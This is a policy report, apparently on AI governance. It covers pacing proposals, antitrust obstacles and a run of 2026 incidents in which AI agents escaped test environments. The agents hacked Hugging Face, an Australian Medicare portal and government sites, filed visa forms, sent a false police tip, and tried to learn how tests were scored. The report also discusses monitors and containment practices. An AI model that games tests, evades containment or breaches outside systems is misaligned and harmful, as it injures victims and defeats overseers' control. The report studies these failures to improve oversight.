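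By November Amodei wanted a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, to limit how far AI can be used to build better AI, and to control the overall pace of development. Under the proposal, regulators could block internal training as well as public releases. Tech Trenches reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. The same training technique can make a model both safer and more capable, so the effect of the exemption depends heavily on who decides what counts as safety research.

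Limiting the pace of AI progress also requires a way to measure it. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' "perplexity" had improved and proposed using the measure to track the pace. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Scores are easy to compare over time if everyone uses the same text. But perplexity describes only the first stage of training, and much of the recent progress in AI agents has come from later stages.

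### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies cannot see whether their rivals are keeping any of these pledges. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, examine both its finished models and how it trains them, and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, and the White House accord of September recommends similar arrangements.

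In an emergency, an evaluator who already knows the company's systems could also tell officials within hours whether an escaped model was under control, instead of spending weeks negotiating for access. This would only work if the evaluator had permission to speak to officials directly and knew whom to call.

A bank supervisor answers to the state and can impose penalties, whereas the evaluators' access so far depends on the companies' own promises. Anthropic sensibly bars the people who review its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, and says their organisation's survival should not depend on Anthropic's business. Embedded evaluators need at least the same independence, because people who share an office with employees for a year may come to share their views.

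### Why antitrust law gets in the way

An AI company may slow down on its own, but it may break the law if it agrees with a competitor to do so. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like an agreement to produce less. Violations can lead to criminal prosecution, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

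Good intentions do not reliably protect companies that agree to limit competition. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed on a three-month delay for safety's sake would risk a similar ruling. A court might be more lenient towards a genuine technical standard, and sharing information about attacks carries even less legal risk. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects such sharing, but it does not cover agreements about how fast to train models.

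Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The companies have since called for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) describe as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because executives who may lawfully meet to discuss release dates could also discuss prices or agree on a safety standard that excludes a cheaper rival.

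The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower model. It lets the US government approve a voluntary agreement between competitors in the interest of national defence, which includes emergency preparedness. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do, and companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. In August 2020, about five months after the COVID-19 national emergency began, FEMA used this procedure to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods.

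Legislation limiting the pace of development would avoid the problem. Competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law, and if the law makes all of them wait, they don't need an agreement among themselves. But a crisis could happen before Congress acts, and companies might then need to suspend similar models at the same time or pool their engineers to trace an attack. Officials could negotiate and approve an agreement for those few actions now, so that the companies' lawyers don't have to decide during the emergency whether their clients may talk to each other.

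## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of readiness

Companies and officials got a partial test of their planning in 2026, when AI agents repeatedly left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of a security company. He puts the real number above 80 and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party.

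The damage was small, so nobody had to evacuate a hospital or restart a payment network. But people still had to notice the intrusions, warn the victims and decide what to shut down, as they would in a larger crisis.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat.

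In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents crashed an internal server, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the server, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July.

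Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The evidence was spread among different people. The leaders handling the July outage treated the outage as an ordinary security fault because they did not know how much the agents were communicating. A legal duty to report near-misses might have covered the outage, but only if OpenAI had understood its significance.

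### How two companies traced one attack

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. The company removed the agents, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was.

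OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that agents had compromised its research systems. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

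The companies made the connection without a public agency. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention CISA, which had rehearsed an AI security incident with OpenAI two years earlier. If both companies had reported to an agency, it could have compared their reports, but before 19 July OpenAI did not know it had anything to report about Hugging Face.

OpenAI shut down the models in several steps. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family most responsible. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down a version it had overlooked. The attack on Hugging Face was long over by then, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July for reasons that outside investigators could not determine.

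### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July, in the first public account, that its models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

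The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the records, which were often millions of words or word fragments long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The researchers noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

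OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators could not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the company's response or its planned repairs. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons and says a separate review of the company's response to misbehaving models is continuing. The public therefore has little independent evidence about how OpenAI handled the warnings, which is what other organisations most need to know to make their own plans.

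Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR itself wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

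### An email to the Medicare agency

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November.

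OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. Two weeks later it published its lessons from the Hugging Face attack, but it still had not told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It told the agency on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

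OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to identify the breach and at least another 29 days to report it, and the government took nine days to tell its own leaders. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a reporting deadline would shorten the second. A contact list and a rule about when to use it would have been enough to shorten the third.

Services Australia has often been slow to report its own data breaches. An audit found that the agency notified the privacy regulator of 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and that 117 of those notifications came at least 50 days after it learned of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. These delays happened even though Australia already had a legal scheme for reporting data breaches, so a new reporting duty for AI companies would also need enforcement.

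### Visa forms, a false tip and other breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. According to TechRadar, the test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Meta also disclosed that its agents had acted without authorisation.

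Anthropic's later disclosures involved less serious behaviour but came after a longer delay. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications to the US State Department in August 2025 and another in May 2026. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October 2026. The department had processed none of the forms. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 forms to August 2026, which would make the delay about two months rather than 14.

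In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) links to a *New York Times* report of 9 October that made both incidents widely known.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in "unexpected ways" (Ruskin, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*). In one case, an agent obtained Census Bureau data using login details left exposed online. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, found a crude, unsuccessful attack on an Education Department website and linked it to agents that were probably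 OpenAI's. The lab also found suspicious activity involving the Navy and the Justice Department but could not establish whose agents were responsible, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. Civil society can detect such incidents from outside, but identifying the agents may require logs that only a developer has.

### How long the warnings took

The table shows the number of days from the start of each event. A dash means the named sources give no date. The Medicare breach was public by 24 September, when iTnews reported it in *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*.

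| Incident and start | Developer identified it | Victim or government told | Public told | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days), though the victim already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face (5 days), 21 July by OpenAI (10 days) | Hugging Face for 16 July, OpenAI for the rest |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | By 24 September (97 days) | iTnews for the public date, Information Age for the rest |
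| Philadelphia police tip, 18 July 2026 | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | By 9 October (83 days) | Political Wire for the public date, PJ Media for the rest |
| 19 visa forms, August 2025 | – | 8 October 2026 (13 to 14 months) | By 9 October 2026 | Political Wire for the public date, PJ Media for the rest |
| One visa form, May 2026 | – | 8 October (4 to 5 months) | By 9 October | Political Wire for the public date, PJ Media for the rest |
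| Three organisations, Anthropic tests from April 2026 | July | – | 30 July (3 to 4 months after the earliest) | PJ Media for the July review, Anadolu Agency for the rest |
| Three companies, Google's Gemini, May 2026 | – | – | About 4 months | TechRadar |

TechRadar gives 84 days for the Medicare notification, probably because it was still 18 June in California when the breach happened.

The Hugging Face attack became public quickly because the victim detected it. Developers found many of the other cases only after that attack, when they began searching old records. The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so it probably makes detection look better than it is.

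An organisation can also lose evidence of a breach if it is warned late. TechRadar points out that organisations often keep security logs for only 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had one week left to save its records of the breach when OpenAI's email arrived.

### What was ready and what people improvised

Some preparation helped. Hugging Face's monitoring system worked, and OpenAI had staff on call and an incident response plan. METR already had a policy of refusing payment for such assessments. Some AI policy groups had also written runbooks, which are step-by-step plans for a sudden crisis. One writer who recommended runbooks in a memo reports hearing that planning based on the memo was very helpful in the response to the Hugging Face attack. The writer has an interest in the idea, heard this second-hand, and does not say who used the plans or how.

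The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure computing, also moved quickly, publishing an analysis six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed it, according to the Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

Hugging Face had to improvise its investigation. It first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker writing them. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. Developers could approve hospitals, utilities and other likely victims for such programmes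 before an attack.

The companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says it delayed its most advanced training runs. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after further incidents, AP reported. Anthropic had already cut off live internet access in its riskiest tests, and in October it extended this to all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, HuffPost reports.

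These measures limited the risk of a repeat, but the companies chose them after the harm and could end them at any time. OpenAI has since begun to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation, who can halt the work and who should warn outsiders. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff who received the June and July alerts let testing continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than additional alerts.

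### The Australian inquiry

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned companies in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the Medicare breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts before contacting anyone, and because its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. He said he had learned that it was better to notify people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also accepted that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending more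 than $500,000 a day on AI models to search its records for more incidents.

OpenAI's disclosure practice appears to have improved. It alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon also supported mandatory disclosure because it would give companies clear expectations.

### Does Australia need an AI crisis plan?

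Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, argued for an AI crisis plan before the Medicare breach became public. They explain in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that the government intended to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis framework, which assigns a lead minister and agency to each listed hazard but does not list AI.

The closest category is a cyber incident, defined much as it is in CISA's playbook. That definition would not cover a chatbot that taught someone to make a biological weapon, so officials following the cyber plan might call the wrong experts and waste time deciding who was in charge.

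Grundy and Sadler want the framework to list AI incidents explicitly, with a plan that sets out who can restrict a model or ask a data centre to isolate it. They want officials to get to know AI companies, data centre operators and foreign counterparts beforehand, then rehearse the plan with them. They also want a review of whether Australia's critical infrastructure law covers the main suppliers of AI computing.

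The Medicare breach supports only part of this argument. It was a cyber incident under the existing definition because an outsider obtained non-public data, so the missing AI category does not explain the delay. OpenAI and the government had no direct line to each other. A crisis plan could have supplied one and saved most of the nine days it took to inform the country's leaders, but it could not have made OpenAI find or report the breach sooner.

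A separate plan could cause confusion if officials had to decide whether an attack was an AI incident or a cyber incident before they knew who was behind it. For breaches like this one, adding AI developers to the cyber plan's contact list would be simpler and probably enough. The case for a dedicated AI plan is stronger for emergencies that have not happened yet, such as a model copying itself or helping make a weapon.

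### Did the incidents open a policy window?

The Hugging Face attack fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but most people didn't experience the damage directly. The Medicare breach was technically simpler but probably meant more to Australian voters, because it involved a public institution they trust.

There is little evidence that the incidents changed opinions of AI. The Straits Times cites a JWS Research survey in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. The survey dates from August, before the Medicare breach became public, so it is at best a baseline for later polls. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack built support in Congress, but this is an advocate's judgement.

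California's legislature questioned officials in August, and the Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review of the breach and began considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Companies changed their behaviour faster, by increasing monitoring, giving quicker warnings and pausing training, but most of these changes remained voluntary.

The law changed least. As of 1 December, the Australian government had not introduced an AI safety bill, though Information Age wrote that the breach had strengthened the case for one in 2027. A new White House task force said in October that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional", but PJ Media notes that the task force's statement named no penalty for companies that failed to do so.

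The incidents may still lead to new law. The American drug law of 1938 passed about eight months after the disaster that prompted it, even though a draft was ready. Mandatory incident reporting has the best chance in Australia, because the government is considering it and OpenAI has told parliament that it would welcome such a requirement. Legislators can still weaken the requirement while drafting it, as California's did with SB 53. To cover the Medicare breach, an Australian law would have to apply to unreleased models and to intrusions that injure nobody.

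## The White House accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the October guidance

The White House and federal agencies responded to the agent incidents before Congress passed any law on them. President Trump signed an accord with six technology companies on 29 September 2026 and announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. On 16 October, three federal agencies published guidance for companies whose agents act without permission. These measures came much faster than legislation could have, but none of them requires a company to disclose break-ins by its agents.

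### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Their missing signatures would matter if a model escaped, because it might well be running on computers rented from Microsoft or Amazon.

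Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

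The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a general promise to identify and resolve problems promptly. But none of the accord's four layers involves telling a victim, a cloud company or the government about a problem. It therefore covers oversight inside each company but omits most of what other organisations would need from it in an emergency.

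The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether legislators or regulators should later make the four layers compulsory. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

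A company that ignored the accord might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which could include a developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. But the accord gives the FTC no new power, and a company that openly withdrew from it would not be deceiving anyone.

### The task force and its deadline

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew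 Ferguson*.

According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter also makes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth members. It lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Its remit includes AI risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. Its report to Trump must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards.

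The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the period began when members adopted the charter at their first meeting on 15 October, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it 1 February. The new Congress will be sitting by either date, so the recommendations could inform a bill.

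At the first meeting, members commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord, but the group soon lost Cairncross when he was dismissed.

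The Justice Department announced its own SI task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI so that two offices do not unknowingly pursue the same company. It also takes over the work of the department's earlier task force for challenging state AI laws, which include the only American rules requiring developers to report AI incidents.

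### A reporting process that nobody has seen yet

Michael's task is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. This system would do more to close the gaps that the summer's incidents exposed than anything else the federal government has started.

The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, summarised by MeriTalk (2026). He said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He cited Anthropic's unauthorised visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He also said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

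The task force currently has less power than the comparison with a police officer suggests. It can summon executives to a meeting and embarrass them in public, but it cannot fine a company for reporting late. The White House could make incident reporting a condition of federal contracts, but that would bind only the companies that want to sell to the government. A duty that covered every developer would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

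On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 information-sharing law already provided part of that protection, but it was about to expire again. The White House's statements about this meeting and the next, on 3 December, did not describe a finished standard.

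Michael still has to decide how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, how quickly the company must do so, and whether prosecutors can use the report. The Justice Department's new task force makes the last question more pressing, because a candid report to one part of the government could help another build a case.

A Pentagon official is also an unusual choice to design a channel that hospitals and water companies may depend on. The Defense Department knows how to handle secret technical information and staffs its offices around the clock. But its habits of secrecy could make it harder for victims and independent researchers to learn what happened, unless the rules specify when officials must pass on a warning.

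### The ten key practices

The October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is more specific. The federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that published the 2025 playbook, wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, as OpenAI was doing in July.

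| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming agent activity |
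| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards their operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI already had an incident when its agents took over an internal server, days before the attack on Hugging Face. California's narrower law would probably not have covered the takeover.

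The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. A thief who copies a model causes a cybersecurity incident. If an agent spends its operator's money without permission, that is a control incident, even if the agent never breaks into anything. The attack on Hugging Face was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

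A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent finding an unguarded route to the internet, but not using it before its test ended, would probably qualify. Companies should set their own criteria for grading incidents and near-misses. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, so for now developers may grade similar events differently.

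The main technical practices are giving agents as little access as possible, watching them with monitors they cannot tamper with, and being able to stop them quickly.

The second practice is for companies to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Reporting is easy to leave out because engineers may consider the exercise finished once they have stopped the agent. A drill that continued until someone reached the right official might have prepared OpenAI better for reporting the Medicare breach.

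The drill practice sets no frequency and does not call for outside participants. A developer could follow it by holding a single drill with only its own engineers. That would be less useful than CISA's 2024 exercises, where companies and officials at least learned whom to call.

The agencies also want companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. A realistic drill might start with an invented message in which a hospital reports that an unknown agent has altered its appointment records. The employee on duty would have to find out whether the agent belonged to the company, decide whether to stop it and work out who should reply to the hospital. Hugging Face noticed its attackers before OpenAI did, so a developer should expect some of its first warnings to come from victims.

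National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, which summarizes all ten practices, explains that investigators should have people check the key facts and should cross-check findings with AI models from a different family. This advice on evidence seems to follow directly from the summer's events, since the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had relied on one of the two models that carried it out. Before restarting its agents, a company should also record its decision and the risk it is accepting, and prepare an after-action report. It should start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

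### Telling victims, officials and the public

Under the eighth practice, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, even if the agents used those systems only to reach another target. The developer should give these victims' response teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agents did. A victim's own logs show which files an intruder opened, but not what it was looking for or where it planned to go next. Developers should also share lessons with the companies that supply their models, tests and computing.

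Under the ninth practice, companies should first meet any legal obligation to report to CISA or the police, then voluntarily tell NIST's AI centre and the NSA's SI Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. The voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. If officials know only that an agent exploited a flaw in a server, they can get the server fixed but can't tell why the agent attacked it.

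Even a well-meaning developer whose agent disrupted an American hospital might need to contact the hospital, CISA, the FBI, the two federal AI centres and one or more state offices. Each has a reason to know, but staff dealing with a fast-moving attack should not have to write six different reports. Michael could improve this by giving them a single place to report and making the government responsible for passing the information on.

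The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This leaves the timing to the company. A company that wanted more facts first, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, could argue that publication was not yet feasible. A fixed deadline would leave less room for delay, but it might force a company to publish before repairing the flaw.

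### What the guidance leaves out

A developer can ignore all ten practices without penalty. The National Law Review article nevertheless predicts that they will become a benchmark, which could happen through the courts. If someone harmed by an agent sues, a judge or jury may have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and a federal list of good practices is an obvious standard to use. Insurers and customers could also copy the definitions into questionnaires and contracts. But the article's author contributes to NIST's AI consortium and may overrate its influence, and the agencies say their document is not legal guidance. A victim can also sue only after the harm, and only if they can find out whose agent was responsible.

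The same article advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations so that the findings stay confidential. That is sensible for the company, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice to give victims timelines and transcripts.

TechRadar's contributor objects that the guidance addresses AI laboratories, while the people who need help are their victims. None of the organisations that the agents reached was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belongs to the guidance's main audience. The objection is only partly fair, because the eighth practice and the inbound reporting channels exist largely to help victims. But a hospital that reads the guidance will not learn what to do when an unfamiliar agent appears in its systems. The contributor recommends that organisations list every agent with access to their systems, give each one its own revocable credentials,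 and store logs where the agents cannot alter them. His security company has an interest in such advice, but the advice would have helped several of the summer's victims.

He also criticises the exclusion of actions that an attacker instructed. In a prompt injection, someone hides commands in a web page or document, and an agent that reads the text may carry them out. If hidden commands lead an agent to email a hospital's patient records to a stranger, the agencies do not treat that as a control incident, even though the hospital has lost the records either way.

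The distinction matters because when an agent misbehaves without instructions, the developer has to find out what is wrong with the model or its training. When an attacker has manipulated the agent, responders have to block the attacker, and existing cybersecurity procedures apply. But nobody may know the cause in the first hours, so it would be safer to start the same emergency response for both and decide later which definition applies.

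NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would deal with cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would deal with misuse, malfunctions and other harmful behaviour. The second part could cover a secure, working model that gives dangerous advice, a case the 2025 playbook left out.

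### Dialogue, speed and the missing role of Congress

Two House Democrats have criticised the task force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or publicity.

Recent history supports Trahan's point about durability. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A future president could dissolve the Super Intelligence Force just as easily. Companies are unlikely to spend heavily on a reporting system that might disappear after the next election. A statute would give them and the officials who receive the reports more reason to invest in one.

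Clayton answers that rules should develop through dialogue. He wants conversations candid enough to keep the government informed at each step without "holding people back", and he points to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

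American finance has had such bodies for decades. Brokers write and enforce many of their own rules through an organisation that can fine members or expel them from the business. This works partly because federal law requires brokers to join and lets the SEC reject the organisation's rules. Without a similar law, an AI version would have no compulsory membership and no strong supervisor. Its members might also fear antitrust suits for agreeing on standards. Clayton's example therefore supports the case for involving Congress.

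His case for speed is stronger. The guidance appeared 17 days after the accord, while Europe took about ten months to write its code of practice. A voluntary document is also easy to correct, which matters because the agencies expect the technology to change how companies apply it.

When the incidents created demand for guidance, the agencies had earlier material and contacts to draw on during the 17 days they took to write it. The AI Action Plan of 2025 had called for such work, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The task force had no comparable draft of a reporting system, and that part of the response has taken longer.

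### Civil society and the December deadlines

Trump said the task force would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds infrastructure providers and AI companies to the list. The companies' contribution is easier to see. The task force met all six signatories of the accord on 3 December, and the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no other participants from outside the government. Officials may have consulted other groups privately, but the public would then be unable to compare those groups' advice with the result.

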